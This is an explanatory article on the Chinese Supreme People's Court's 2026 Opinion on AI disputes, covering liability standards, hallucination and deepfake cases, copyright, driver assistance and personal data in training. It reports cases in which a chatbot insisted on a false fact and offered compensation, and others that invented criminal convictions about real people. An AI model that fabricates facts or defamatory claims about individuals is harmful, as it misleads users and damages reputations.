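# The Supreme People's Court and China's rules on artificial intelligence

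## Who makes the rules on AI in China, and what can the Supreme People's Court add?

The Supreme People's Court (SPC), China's highest court, decides appeals and issues general rules and guidance to every lower court in the country. On 7 September 2026 it issued its first guidance on how courts should decide disputes over artificial intelligence, the Opinions on Lawfully Trying Cases Involving AI Disputes (the 2026 Opinion). An "opinion" here is a policy document addressed to judges, not a judgment in a particular case as it would be in the United States. Its 24 articles cover intellectual property, evidence, crime, and who pays when a stranger clones someone's voice, a chatbot defames a real person, or a self-driving car causes an accident. China has no general AI law, as the SPC (最高人民法院) acknowledged in its release *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), so the drafters worked from existing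 statutes.

Since 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, data and AI services, has issued a series of measures, often jointly with other ministries. They set out what a company must do before and while it offers an AI service: file its algorithm with the authorities, assess the service's security, label the content it generates, and keep out illegal content. A court gets involved only if somebody sues, and it then decides who bears a loss that has already happened. Zhao makes the same distinction in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, where regulators shape how companies develop and use AI, and the SPC supplies the benchmark for responsibility once AI has caused harm.

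The CAC can act on a scale that lawsuits cannot match. In July 2026 it reported that, in the first stage of a campaign against abuses of AI, it had dealt with more than 14,000 offending products and removed over six million items of illegal information, according to the July issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所). But taking a product offline does not compensate a person whose face was used in a video.

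### The regulators' measures and the laws above them

Chinese legal norms form a ladder. Laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee stand near the top, below only the constitution. Regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, come next, and below them come departmental rules, which ministries and bodies such as the CAC make. The Civil Code, in force since January 2021, and the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, are laws. Most of the CAC's main AI measures are departmental rules. The exception is the set of labelling measures from 2025, which came out as a normative document, a form that ranks lower still:

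| Measure | In force | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic recommendation | March 2022 | File algorithms that can sway public opinion, and assess their security |
| Deep synthesis (synthetic voices, images, text, virtual people) | January 2023 | File the algorithm, and label content that could mislead |
| Generative AI services (the Interim Measures) | August 2023 | Assess and file public-facing services that can sway opinion, and control their content |
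| Labelling of AI-generated content | September 2025 | Mark content visibly and in the file's metadata |
| Human-like interactive services | July 2026 | Tell users that they are dealing with an AI, and guard against emotional dependence |

Xie, Ren and Zhou (解, 任 and 周, 2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, trace the measures to three parent statutes: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the PIPL. The legislature has since amended the Cybersecurity Law, and Merits & Tree's January bulletin described the amended version, in force since January 2026, as a foundation for AI governance. The CAC and four other bodies jointly issued the newest measure in the table, according to the firm's May bulletin.

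The same conduct can fall under both systems. The 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms forbid companies from using what they know of a shopper's habits to set unreasonably different prices, a duty they owe to the regulator. Liu (刘, 2026) reported in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* that, under the 2026 Opinion, a business that does this and causes loss is also liable to the shopper.

### What a civil court can do with a CAC rule

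Suppose a company leaves its synthetic videos unlabelled, and someone harmed by one of them sues. The judge cannot order payment solely because the company breached the labelling measures. The SPC's 2009 provisions on citing legal norms list what a civil judgment may rest on: laws, official interpretations of laws, judicial interpretations, State Council regulations and certain local regulations. Departmental rules and the normative documents below them are not on that list, though departmental rules are on the list for administrative cases, in which a citizen or company sues a government agency. However, Article 6 of the same provisions allows a judge to rely on an unlisted normative document in the reasoning of the judgment, after checking that the document is lawful and valid.

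A CAC rule therefore has to enter a civil case by way of a statute, and the usual route is the concept of fault. Chinese law has three standards of liability for harm:

- Under **fault liability**, in the first paragraph of Civil Code Article 1165, the defendant pays only if the claimant shows that it acted wrongly or carelessly.
- Under **presumed fault**, in the second paragraph, the burden flips, and the defendant pays unless it shows that it was not at fault. Article 69 of the PIPL does this for organisations whose handling of personal information causes harm.
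- Under **no-fault liability**, in Article 1166, the defendant pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. A manufacturer's liability for a defective product is the familiar example.

The second and third standards apply only where a law provides for them, and the SPC made ordinary fault the default for AI in Article 3 of the 2026 Opinion. "Law" here has its strict meaning, so neither a CAC departmental rule nor an SPC opinion could put chatbot companies under no-fault liability. A CAC rule can, however, help a judge decide what a careful company would have done.

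The Guangzhou Internet Court reasoned in this way in February 2024, in one of the early Chinese judgments mentioned in *人工智能的法律探究* (King & Wood Mallesons 金杜律师事务所, 2024). A rights holder sued an AI service for copyright infringement over images of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. Drawing on the Interim Measures, the court found that the service had not taken reasonable care because it had no complaints channel, did not warn users about infringement and did not label its pictures. In a case like this, breach of a regulator's rule is evidence of carelessness, but the claimant still has to prove the rest of the claim.

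The preamble to the 2026 Opinion fits the same scheme. In it, the SPC names eight statutes as the Opinion's basis, but no CAC measures. The statutes are the Civil Code, the PIPL, the Civil Procedure Law, and the laws on cybersecurity, data security, copyright, unfair competition and consumer protection.

### The SPC's own instruments

The SPC has several ways of telling lower courts what the law means, some more authoritative than others. The most authoritative is the judicial interpretation (司法解释), a formal rule on how to apply a statute, which a lower court can cite as the basis of a judgment. The SPC draws on many past cases to write it but does not tie it to any one of them. Interpretations are slow to make. *Remarks on the Amended Arbitration Law at the Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre*, a post on the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, explains that the legislature's Legislative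 Affairs Commission reviews each one and may require amendments. The post, written by a member of an expert committee of the SPC's international commercial court, gives some time in 2027 as the expected date for the interpretation on the amended Arbitration Law and says it is unclear how far interpretations bind anyone outside the court system.

Opinions (意见) belong to a class that Supreme People's Court Monitor (2025) calls policy documents, also known as "judicial normative documents". They are not on the 2009 list, so a judge cannot base a judgment on one.

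China does not have binding precedent in the common-law sense, but the SPC edits and publishes selected judgments for other judges to follow. Guiding cases carry the most weight. The SPC's adjudication committee, its highest internal decision-making body, approves each one, and a court facing similar facts should refer to its main points. A former SPC judge whom the blog quotes calls them "de facto binding". It is hard to say how a guiding case ranks against an opinion, since judges use both in their reasoning and neither as the legal basis. Reference cases rank below guiding cases and are collected in the People's Court Case Database, which the SPC launched in early 2024 and which held 5,216 cases by 23 December 2025. Typical cases are the oldest and loosest form. The SPC has published them in its Gazette since 1985, sometimes jointly with ministries, and has never laid down how they rank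 among themselves. Judges can also send questions of law to the Court Answers Platform, an internal service.

Zhang Jun, the SPC's president, prefers to address new problems through cases rather than documents, because the court can publish cases faster. The SPC has chosen to leave some questions about AI entirely to cases.

A district judge deciding a deepfake claim cannot cite the 2026 Opinion as the basis of her judgment, so she cites the relevant article of the Civil Code. She may then use the Opinion to explain how she reads that article, because the SPC's 2018 guidance on judicial reasoning expressly lets judges argue from SPC documents that are not judicial interpretations. She has some room to disagree with the Opinion, but the judges who hear the appeal will have read it too. Judges also cannot cite the SPC's meeting minutes as a basis, but Supreme People's Court Monitor observes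 that lower judges generally follow them because they express the SPC's position. Lower judges will probably pay at least as much attention to the Opinion, which was published and which the adjudication committee had gone through line by line.

Zhao says that such opinions create no new law and only guide courts in applying existing law. In Legal Daily's (法治日报's) *规则转译* (2026), the law professor Sun Haoliang similarly describes the Opinion as a translation of existing statutes into AI settings, not a separate set of rules. They are right about the Opinion's form, but its substance goes a little further. For example, the notice rule in Civil Code Article 1195 concerns online services whose users infringe someone's rights, and the SPC now has courts apply it to companies whose own models produced the offending text. The drafters defended this step as an analogy. When a supreme court tells every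 other court to draw the same analogy, the result is close to a new rule, even though judges may not cite it as one.

### How the SPC made the 2026 Opinion

The SPC set up a drafting group in 2025. According to *Supreme People's Court's AI Policy Document: the Backstory* (2026), a post on the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, the SPC's Research Office led the work, and the Third Civil Division, which handles intellectual property, contributed heavily. The SPC followed its usual practice in choosing an opinion over a judicial interpretation, according to the post, because it drafts interpretations slowly and means them to last, and neither suits a technology at this stage.

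The group first read policy documents and statutes, reviewed the AI questions that judges had most often put to the Court Answers Platform, collected the rules in relevant database cases and looked at foreign law. It then consulted local courts, industry representatives, scholars and government departments, according to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (People's Court Daily (人民法院报), 2026). It did not consult the general public. By contrast, when the SPC drafted a 90-article judicial interpretation of the Company Law, it published the draft for comment from 30 September to 20 October 2025.

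There is no record of which departments the drafters consulted. Supreme People's Court Monitor infers a list from the national intellectual property plans for 2025 and 2026, which make the SPC and several other bodies jointly responsible for improving the protection rules for AI. On that reasoning, the drafters probably consulted the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (the Communist Party body whose office is, in practice, the CAC), the industry ministry, the market regulator, the patent and trademark office and the party's publicity department. The author acknowledges that this is a guess, but it is a reasonable one. If it is right, the CAC had a chance to comment on the opinion, which does not rely on any of the CAC's measures.

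The SPC announced on 20 April 2026 that it was drafting guidelines on AI disputes. At the same time, its vice-president, Tao Kaiyuan, said courts had concluded 908 disputes in the related field of data ownership and transactions in 2025, up 25.6 per cent from the year before (Cao, 2026, *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes*). The SPC favoured a cautious, case-by-case approach until the guidelines were ready, according to MLex's *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes*.

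The adjudication committee approved the draft in general but sent it back for changes. People's Court Daily describes three of them:

- In Article 4 the drafters added protection for the dead, whose names and likenesses companies and individuals had begun to "revive" with AI.
- In Article 17 they turned help with evidence into a duty. Courts must now guide the parties on what they need to prove and, on technical questions, bring in lay assessors, forensic experts and technical investigators.
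- Article 20, on crime, is wholly new. It creates no offence, but confirms that existing criminal law reaches, for instance, a driver who fits a device to fool the car's driver-assistance monitoring and then causes a serious accident.

The drafters could not agree on whether AI-generated work can have copyright, or on how the law should treat training a model on copyrighted works without permission, so they left both questions out. Liu reports that Li Jian, who heads the Third Civil Division, said opinions on both had differed widely. The committee endorsed the drafters' plan to first guide lower courts through reference cases and answers on the platform, and to write a rule when conditions allowed.

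An earlier document from the SPC (最高人民法院) with a similar title, *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见* (2022), instead covers how courts use AI in their own work.

### What courts and regulators are to do together

Articles 21 to 24, the last part of the 2026 Opinion, cover working methods, including which court should hear a case. According to *以人为本智能向善* (People's Court Daily, 人民法院报, 2026), a higher court should take over a case from a lower one when major interests are at stake, when the judgment would set a rule, or when courts need a common standard. In Article 22, the SPC tells courts to make full use of the case database. Together, these provisions might close the copyright gaps. A higher court would decide a hard case, the SPC would edit the judgment into a reference case, and a judge elsewhere would find it in the database and follow it.

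The rest covers how courts are to work with industry regulators, mediation bodies and experts to settle disputes early, preferably before trial. Zhao adds that the SPC wants courts to coordinate with cyberspace regulators, the police, prosecutors and market regulators. The idea already had support in the lower courts. In September 2025 Zhao Changxin, vice-president of the Beijing Internet Court, proposed that courts promptly report problems they meet in AI cases to much the same authorities, as China Daily reported in *Judges call for joint oversight of AI expansion* (2025). The CAC can make every provider add a missing safeguard, whereas a judge who sees the same gap in case after case can award damages only to the people who sued.

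According to a summary in Supreme People's Court Monitor, the administrative law scholar Ma Chao argues that collaboration between courts and government agencies lacks comprehensive procedural rules and outside oversight, which raises doubts about judicial neutrality. Ma was writing about administrative litigation, where the agency is the defendant. The concern is weaker in an ordinary AI dispute between a user and a company, because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is not a party. It is stronger when a company challenges a CAC penalty before judges who also depend on the CAC to help settle their other AI cases.

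## When must an AI company pay for what its system produces?

Lower courts had been answering this question for more than two years before the 2026 Opinion, at first in disputes over pictures. In the Guangzhou Ultraman case, the character's Chinese licensee sued a company whose website let paying members generate pictures of Ultraman by typing a request. The company passed the requests to another firm's model and sent back the results. The Guangzhou Internet Court held that the pictures copied and adapted the original character, ordered the company to prevent more of them, and awarded 10,000 yuan (about US$1,400) of the 300,000 yuan the licensee had sought. It refused to order the company to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the company had not done the training.

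A copyright owner must prove fault to get damages, but not to get an order to stop. The damages therefore depended on the judges' finding, which drew on the Interim Measures, that safeguards were missing. Those safeguards were not equally relevant to the harm. With a complaints channel, the licensee could have stopped the copying sooner, and a warning might have deterred some users, but a label only shows that a machine drew the picture.

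The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against a different kind of business in its own Ultraman case later in 2024. Users of this platform could upload pictures of a character, train a small add-on model on them and share it, so that other users could generate the character too. The court treated the users as the infringers and the platform as their helper. It considered how famous Ultraman was, how the platform made money, how easily it could have noticed the copying and what it had done to prevent it. The court concluded that the platform should have known about the infringement and awarded 30,000 yuan, which the appeal court upheld that December. The lack of formal safeguards mattered less here than in the Guangzhou case. Even with a perfect complaints page, a platform could still have lost, because it could have recognised Ultraman without receiving a complaint.

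### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

In the next case, a user surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot in June 2025 about applying to a university, and its answer described a campus inaccurately. When Liang objected, the chatbot's reply still stated that the campus existed and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if this was wrong. After Liang pasted in the university's own admissions information, the next reply acknowledged the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed the claim in a judgment that the press reported in January 2026.

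The court held that the AI system's promise did not bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot make a binding declaration or act as the company's agent. The company had not made the promise itself either.

The harder issue was which standard of liability applied. If a chatbot is a product, a false answer might count as a defect, and no-fault liability would apply. The court instead classed the application as a service under Article 2 of the Interim Measures and applied the ordinary fault standard, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*. It added that generative AI lacks the standardised, stable qualities that product law assumes an inspector can check. The second reason is stronger, because Article 2 was written to define which businesses the CAC's rules cover, not to decide who is liable for a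 false answer.

Because the court had chosen to base liability on fault, it had to say what a careful provider does. It separated three obligations, as the law firm Gowling WLG points out in its note on the case. A provider must keep out content that the law prohibits, warn users clearly that answers may be wrong, and use generally available technical methods to make answers more reliable. It does not have to guarantee that every answer is true. The court counted in the company's favour that it had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window, and that its system looked up documents before answering.

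So compliance helped the company in Hangzhou, just as failing to comply had hurt the website in Guangzhou. It is hard to tell how much it helped, because Liang had not shown any actual loss and would probably have lost the case anyway. A harder test would be a case in which the provider had every warning in place but a user missed an application deadline because of a false answer.

Another provider did have to pay for a hallucination, a false statement that an AI system makes up. People's Court Daily discusses Liang's case, which it calls the first of its kind in the country, alongside one in which an AI invented a criminal charge and the court held the provider liable. The two results are compatible because the harms differ. An invented campus wastes a reader's time and may cost money if the reader relies on it, whereas an invented criminal charge damages somebody's reputation, which the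 Civil Code protects as a personality right. The victim may also never have used the chatbot or seen its warnings.

### How judges are to look for fault

In Article 3 of the 2026 Opinion, the SPC made ordinary fault, the Hangzhou court's starting point, the national default. Zhao reports that the SPC chose this standard because heavier liability could discourage innovation while the technology and the industry are young.

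Article 3 also lists factors for judges to weigh, including the setting in which people use the system, how autonomously it acts, how open the company is about it, and how serious and widespread the possible harm is. For developers and providers, judges look at the precautions they took and what was technically possible. For users, judges look at how far the person could foresee and control the damage. In Article 2, the SPC adds that judges should distinguish general-purpose models from specialised ones, and open models from closed ones.

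The factors on the list have no set weights, so two judges could read the same facts differently. The list still helps judges distinguish between cases such as a false dosage from a hospital's medication assistant and a false dosage in a chatbot's short story, where the words are similar but the settings are very different. Because judges consider what was technically possible, the standard of care will rise as methods improve. A company that ran no accuracy check in 2024 because none existed may have no excuse for omitting one in 2027. A safeguard that the CAC requires, such as a completed security assessment, counts as a precaution, but the SPC has not given companies immunity for following the regulators' rules.

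### What changes after a complaint

Article 7 covers output that harms personality rights, such as reputation and privacy. When a generative AI system produces such content by itself, the provider is liable if the person affected notifies it and the provider fails to take prompt action, such as stopping the system from generating the content. The notice must include the complainant's real identity and preliminary evidence of the infringement.

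If a user deliberately prompts the system to produce the content, for example to defame a neighbour, the user is liable. The provider also becomes a defendant if it receives a notice and then fails to stop the output or block the prompts. In these cases the SPC cites the notice rule in Civil Code Article 1195 directly, rather than by analogy, as it does for unprompted content.

Under Article 1195, an online service that ignores a notice shares liability only for the additional harm that follows. The part of Article 7 on spontaneous output makes the provider liable for "the harm caused", without that limit. A claimant could therefore argue that a company that ignores a complaint must also pay for harm that occurred before the complaint. The company would reply that a rule borrowed from Article 1195 should keep its limit. That is probably the better reading, because the drafters defended Article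 7 as an analogy to Article 1195.

Readings differ on whether a provider can be liable without a notice. In *开源创新能有多大容错空间？* (Guangming Online 光明网, 2026), Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, reads Article 7 as limiting liability to providers that fail to act in time. But according to People's Court Daily, members of the SPC's adjudication committee would not rule out using Civil Code Article 1197, the red-flag rule. Under that rule, an online service that knew or should have known of a user's infringement is liable even if nobody complained. The Opinion does not give the rule its own article, but the drafters discussed it in a separate commentary on how to apply the Opinion.

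The committee's position fits the text better. Article 7 sets out when a provider is liable after a notice but does not exclude liability in other circumstances, and Article 3 still applies to careless conduct of every kind. But a red flag that appears only in commentary carries little weight with a district judge, and the word "prudently" in Article 7's heading weighs against the committee's position.

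### Is a chatbot company a publisher or a host?

Under Article 9 of the regulators' Interim Measures, a provider bears the responsibility of a producer of online content, as though it had written the chatbot's answers itself. But in its own Article 7, the SPC treats the provider much more like the host of a discussion forum, who must deal with a libellous post once they learn of it.

The two are legally compatible. Article 9 is a departmental rule about a company's duties to the state, and the CAC can penalise a provider for an answer even if the person named in it has no claim for money. Even the Interim Measures treat a provider as a producer only up to a point, since Article 14 requires it to stop illegal output and correct the model once it discovers the problem. Treating a provider as a producer would still make a practical difference, because a newspaper that falsely reports a conviction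 cannot usually defend itself by saying that the victim had not yet complained.

Zhou Jiahai, who heads the SPC's Research Office, explained the choice in *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (CCTV News 央视新闻, 2026). He said that a model's output depends on its training data, its parameters and the user's prompt. Providers cannot know in advance what everyone will type, and there is too much output for them to predict, review and intercept each infringing item. Once they receive a notice, they can and should act. The drafters also argued that AI infringement closely resembles older kinds of online infringement.

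Zhou's argument is a good reason not to make providers check every sentence, but it is weaker evidence that they are hosts. When a forum user posts a libel, the victim can sue that user for the harm done before the forum learned of it. But if a model makes up the libel in answer to an innocent question, there is no such user to sue. Unless the provider is liable, the victim bears all the harm done before the provider learned of the libel.

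The victim must also discover the harm before giving notice of it. A forum post is usually public and searchable, but a chatbot's answer appears only to the person who asked. An employer may ask a chatbot about a job applicant, read of a fraud conviction that never happened and hire someone else without saying why, so the applicant never knows to send a notice. Even after a notice, the company has no single page to take down. The same false claim may come back when the next person words the question differently, and blocking every answer that mentions the name would also block true answers about everyone who shares it.

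Providers have options between checking everything and waiting for complaints. A company could test whether its chatbot makes up crimes by private individuals, and have it decline to describe a criminal record when it finds no reliable source. Article 3 leaves judges free to find a company careless for not taking such steps. The courts have yet to settle whether they will do so when the company has not yet received a notice, and this is the most important open question about the Opinion.

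### One invented conviction, before and after notice

Suppose that Lin, an accountant, has never been in trouble with the law. On 1 March a potential client asks a chatbot about her, and it replies that a court convicted her of embezzlement in 2021. The client goes elsewhere, and Lin loses a contract worth 40,000 yuan. She finds out on 1 April.

For the March loss she has no claim under Article 7, because nobody had notified the provider. She can still rely on Article 3 and Civil Code Article 1165, but she has to prove that the provider was careless and that this caused her to lose the contract. A missing complaints channel would be poor evidence, because she did not know of the answer in March and so could not have used the channel. Better evidence would be that the chatbot kept inventing convictions in internal tests and the provider released it without fixing the problem. If the provider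 already knew about the false answer from its own monitoring, she could add the red-flag argument.

On 2 April Lin sends the provider a screenshot, a copy of her identity card and an official certificate that she has no criminal record. If the provider blocks the statement the next day and checks that differently worded questions do not bring it back, it has probably done what Article 7 requires. If it does nothing, and in May a second client reads the same answer and cancels a 60,000-yuan contract, Lin has a much stronger claim for that sum. She needs to prove the notice, the provider's failure to act and the loss that followed, but she no longer needs to know how the model works or what the engineers tested.

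If a rival accountant had instead written a prompt designed to produce a fake news story about Lin's conviction and sent the story to Lin's clients, he would be liable from the start. The provider would become liable with him if it ignored Lin's notice.

### Proof in copyright claims

Copyright owners are in a somewhat better position. According to Liu, Li Jian said that a company cannot escape liability by arguing that a machine made the picture, and that responsibility should match each party's control and duty of care. Judges look at the technology and business model, each party's role in producing the content, who supplied the relevant training data, what precautions each party took and who profited. The judges in the Hangzhou Ultraman case had considered much the same factors. Li's list does not include whether the company had been notified of the infringement, so the owner of a famous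 character may be able to recover for copying that took place before any complaint.

The owner must first show that the defendant's system generated the disputed content and that the content is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence of where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model works, with scientific support if necessary. The SPC requires this of developers because outsiders cannot obtain the evidence. Presumed fault would shift the entire burden to the developer, but here the owner must still prove the first two points. A user also infringes if they knew or should have known of an earlier work and generate something substantially similar to it without an excuse such as fair use.

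Courts can enforce these rules only if companies hand over their records. Cheng (程, 2026) notes in *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* that when a party withholds documents or electronic data without good reason, the court may sanction it by accepting the other side's claim that the evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it. Zhao expects records of training data to become important in litigation as well as for compliance. But a company like the Guangzhou website may have no such records, because it rents its model from someone else. The SPC places this burden on developers, and an owner who sues only the website may need the developer's evidence too.

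### Products, cars and open-source code

No-fault liability for defective products still applies when the product contains AI, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that catches fire. The SPC's Opinion includes an article on what counts as an AI product and how to identify a defect. The line between products and services will be hardest to draw for software that controls equipment. The Hangzhou court called a chatbot a service because nobody can inspect its quality against a stable standard, but that reason sounds much less convincing for a program that steers a car.

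Most current accident claims involve driver assistance, which requires a person to keep watching the road, rather than fully automated driving. *"临危甩锅"成历史* (National Business Daily, 每日经济新闻, 2026) describes a familiar complaint that the system switches off a second before the crash and leaves the driver to take the blame. In February 2026 the SPC published a guiding case on dangerous driving in which it treated a person who had turned on driver assistance as still the driver. Under the new Opinion, the manufacturer can still be liable in such cases. If a defect in the car and the driver's fault together cause the harm, the victim can claim against the driver, the manufacturer and the seller.

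Civil Code Article 1172 governs how parties liable for the same harm divide the compensation. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explained on CCTV News's *新闻1+1* (2026) that each pays according to its responsibility, or equally if the court cannot separate their shares. Suppose a car's assistance system fails to detect a stopped lorry while the driver is looking at a phone, and a passenger suffers a loss of one million yuan. Leaving insurance aside, if the court assigns 60 per cent of the responsibility to the driver and 40 per cent to the manufacturer, they owe 600,000 and 400,000 yuan respectively. If it cannot determine the shares, each owes 500,000. Neither has to cover the other's part, so if the driver has no money, the passenger does not receive the driver's share.

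The division depends on data that the manufacturer usually holds, and courts may require manufacturers, sellers and operators to supply complete and authentic event records. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which went to the legislature on 25 August 2026, would penalize the manufacturer or importer of a fully automated car for a traffic violation committed while automated driving is on. Cars with only driver assistance would stay under the ordinary rules.

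The SPC lowered the risk of liability for developers of open-source software, which is published for others to use and modify. If someone offers code modules for AI development free of charge and publicly explains their functions and security risks, and another person then uses them to infringe somebody's rights, a court may, but does not have to, find the original developer not liable. Shen justifies this on the grounds that the developer earns nothing from the later use and cannot control it. The court also considers the licence, the developer's safety measures and how much the developer disclosed.

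The lawyer You Yunting (游云庭, 2026), in *最高院出台新规*, doubts that the leading Chinese models would qualify. He read the licences of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B and found standard disclaimers of warranty and liability, but no account of what the models do or how they might cause harm. His warning is useful, but the SPC requires a public explanation and does not require it to be in the licence, so the technical documents that developers publish with a model might be enough. The phrase "some code modules" raises a bigger doubt, because it easily fits a software library but may not cover a complete trained model that anyone can download and run.

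## How do courts apply the rules on personal data, faces, voices and prices?

Developers train models on text and pictures collected from the internet, including a great deal about identifiable people, such as staff pages and social media posts. Under Article 13 of the PIPL, a company needs a legal ground to handle this personal information. The best-known ground is consent, but another covers information that people have published themselves or that is otherwise lawfully public, as long as the company stays within a "reasonable scope". Under Article 27, the company may not use such information if the person expressly refuses, and it needs consent if the use would have a major effect on the person's rights and interests.

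The legislature passed the PIPL in 2021, before chatbots became popular, and did not specify whether training a model falls within a reasonable scope. The regulators' Interim Measures did not settle the point either, as they require providers to obtain consent for personal information in training data or rely on another legal ground. In Article 6 of the 2026 Opinion, the SPC accepts that training can qualify. A developer that uses lawfully public information within a reasonable scope generally does not infringe anyone's rights unless the person concerned has expressly refused. The developer still needs consent if the use would have a major effect on that person.

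Judges had found "reasonable scope" hard to apply, according to People's Court Daily, so the drafters listed factors in three groups. The first is whether the use is necessary and appropriate for what the model does. The second is the type of information, how sensitive it is and how its use might affect the person. The third is the setting in which the person published it and the uses they could reasonably have expected.

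### A hiring model trained on public profiles

Suppose a company copies two million public profiles from a professional networking site to train a model that ranks job applicants. One profile belongs to Chen, an engineer. It lists her employers, shows her photograph and mentions a year off for cancer treatment.

Her work history is clearly relevant to a hiring model but her photograph is not, so a court could well find that copying the photograph went too far. The company would also struggle to defend its use of the cancer note, because health information is "sensitive" under PIPL Article 28 and a company may handle it only for a specific purpose and with sufficient need.

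The expected uses are more debatable. Chen published her profile for recruiters, and the company would argue that recruiting software is close to that purpose. She would reply that she never expected her career to help a machine grade strangers. The company probably has the better argument on her work history, because Article 6 would achieve little if it required people to have foreseen model training specifically. In *生成式人工智能训练语料的个人信息保护研究*, the law professor Zhang Xinbao (张新宝, 2024) had already proposed reading the purpose of publication generously so that developers could use public information. He would still require consent for information that is not public.

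It is also unclear what counts as a major effect. Losing a job opportunity is major for the applicant, but it results from using the finished model. Training on Chen's profile may barely affect her. If the model alone later rejects her for a job, PIPL Article 24 lets her demand an explanation and refuse the decision. Training could have a major effect on her if the model memorised her profile and repeated the cancer note to employers. A judge who counted every later use of the model as an effect of training would in practice require consent from all two million people.

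Chen can refuse only if she knows that a company wants her data. PIPL Article 17 requires companies to inform people before handling their information and makes no express exception for public information, but the SPC does not mention this duty in Article 6. She could write on her profile that she does not allow AI training. This should count, because Article 6 does not say what form a refusal must take, but few people will think of it. If she objects after the training, the company can leave her profile out of the next model's training data, but it cannot easily remove its influence from the current model.

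Wang Wanqing (王婉清, 2026), in *机器学习中已公开个人数据的合法利用路径*, also finds that people struggle to control how developers use their public data. She proposes that developers disclose their training data once a product is on the market, so that people can intervene. Zhang Xinbao wants people to keep their rights but accepts that technical constraints will limit those rights. Without the disclosure Wang proposes, the right to refuse is of little use to most people.

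Regulators can find out more than Chen can, because the Interim Measures let them require a provider to explain where its training data came from. Caixin Global's *China's AI Boom Raises the Stakes for Personal Data Protection* (2026) describes further duties that regulators are drafting for large-scale handlers of personal information, such as encryption, de-identification and access controls. These would help protect Chen's data while the company holds it, but she would not learn from them that the company has it.

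### Why the choice of claim matters

If Chen does find out and sues, the burden of proof depends on which right she relies on. The Opinion makes fault liability the default, but PIPL Article 69 takes precedence for claims over personal information, so fault is still presumed in those claims.

Suppose that the model repeats her cancer note to a recruiter, who then drops her. If she sues for breach of privacy under the Civil Code, she has to prove that the company was careless, and most of the evidence will be inside the company. If she sues for infringement of her rights in personal information, Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires the company to prove that it was not at fault. Under the same article, the court can award her loss or the company's gain, and if it cannot work out either, it can set a sum to fit the circumstances.

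She still has to show that the company handled her information, infringed her rights and caused her harm. The presumption of fault doesn't help her if the court finds that the company stayed within a reasonable scope, because then it has not infringed her rights. Article 6 may therefore matter more than Article 69 for a developer facing a complaint only about training.

A company may have to prove that it protected its customers' data adequately. *Information Technology 2026* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in the Beijing Chaoyang District People's Court in which a customer booked airline tickets through a travel platform and then received scam messages containing the correct flight details. The platform could not show that it had adequate access controls, encryption and security procedures, so the court held it liable. The customer could hardly have proved from outside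 the company which of these had failed.

Zhang Xinbao would let a company defend itself by showing that it had met the regulators' requirements. The defence would make compliance more predictable, but it could undo much of the benefit of Article 69. A security assessment completed before launch is poor evidence that the company protected a particular customer's record a year later. The SPC did not adopt the defence.

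### The earlier rules on facial recognition

The SPC issued detailed rules on facial recognition in a 2021 judicial interpretation, which took effect on 1 August, three months before the PIPL. The interpretation listed conduct that infringes people's rights, such as unlawfully using facial recognition to identify customers in hotels, shopping centres and banks. A business could not rely on consent if it had made a face scan a condition of a service that did not need one, or had bundled the consent with other permissions. Building managers who made a face scan the only way in had to offer a reasonable alternative to residents who objected. A business that claimed to have handled the data lawfully had to prove it.

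The SPC has since taken a similar approach to other data. In a guiding case that Zhang and colleagues summarise, a platform required all users to provide extra profile information and argued that they had provided it voluntarily. The court held that the platform needed only a phone number for its core service, and that consent was invalid without a genuine way to opt out.

The SPC issued an interpretation on facial recognition in 2021, before the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security brought their own dedicated measures into force in June 2025. The interpretation is a stronger instrument than the SPC's 2026 opinion, because a judge can base a judgment on an interpretation but not on an opinion.

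### Copied faces and voices

Under the regulators' 2023 deep synthesis rules, a company that offers tools for editing faces or voices must prompt its users to inform the person whose face or voice is being edited and to get that person's separate consent, meaning consent to this particular use. The rules do not expressly require the company to check that the user has obtained consent, so a dishonest user can ignore the prompt.

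Si Yanli, deputy head of the SPC's Research Office, told CCTV News that faking a voice convincingly now costs only a few yuan. She also mentioned an illegal trade in "one-click undress" software. Sellers of this software probably don't remind users to get consent from the people in the images.

Under Article 4 of the SPC's Opinion, it is an infringement to generate a recognisable digital figure from someone's name or likeness without consent and then use or publish it, unless a law provides otherwise. It is also an infringement to use someone's speech as training material without consent to produce a recognisable imitation. If someone makes the copy behave improperly or tell lies and this damages a person's reputation, that person can also bring a reputation claim, even if they are not the person copied. For example, a businessman could claim if a cloned newsreader falsely accused him of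 fraud.

The consent rule on digital figures requires use or publication, so it does not clearly cover a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on his phone. The colleague could invoke Civil Code Article 1019, which also prohibits making a person's likeness without consent. The consent rule on voices does not require publication, but it does require that the person's own voice be used as training material. A company that trained its model on a hired soundalike would fall outside the wording, even if listeners thought they were hearing the original speaker.

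The voice rule builds on an April 2024 judgment by the Beijing Internet Court, which Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) calls China's first on an AI-generated voice. A voice actor surnamed Yin had made recordings for a media company, which owned the copyright in them. The media company gave them to a software company, which built a text-to-speech product from them. Another company bought the product and offered it on its own platform, and Yin discovered that her voice was being used.

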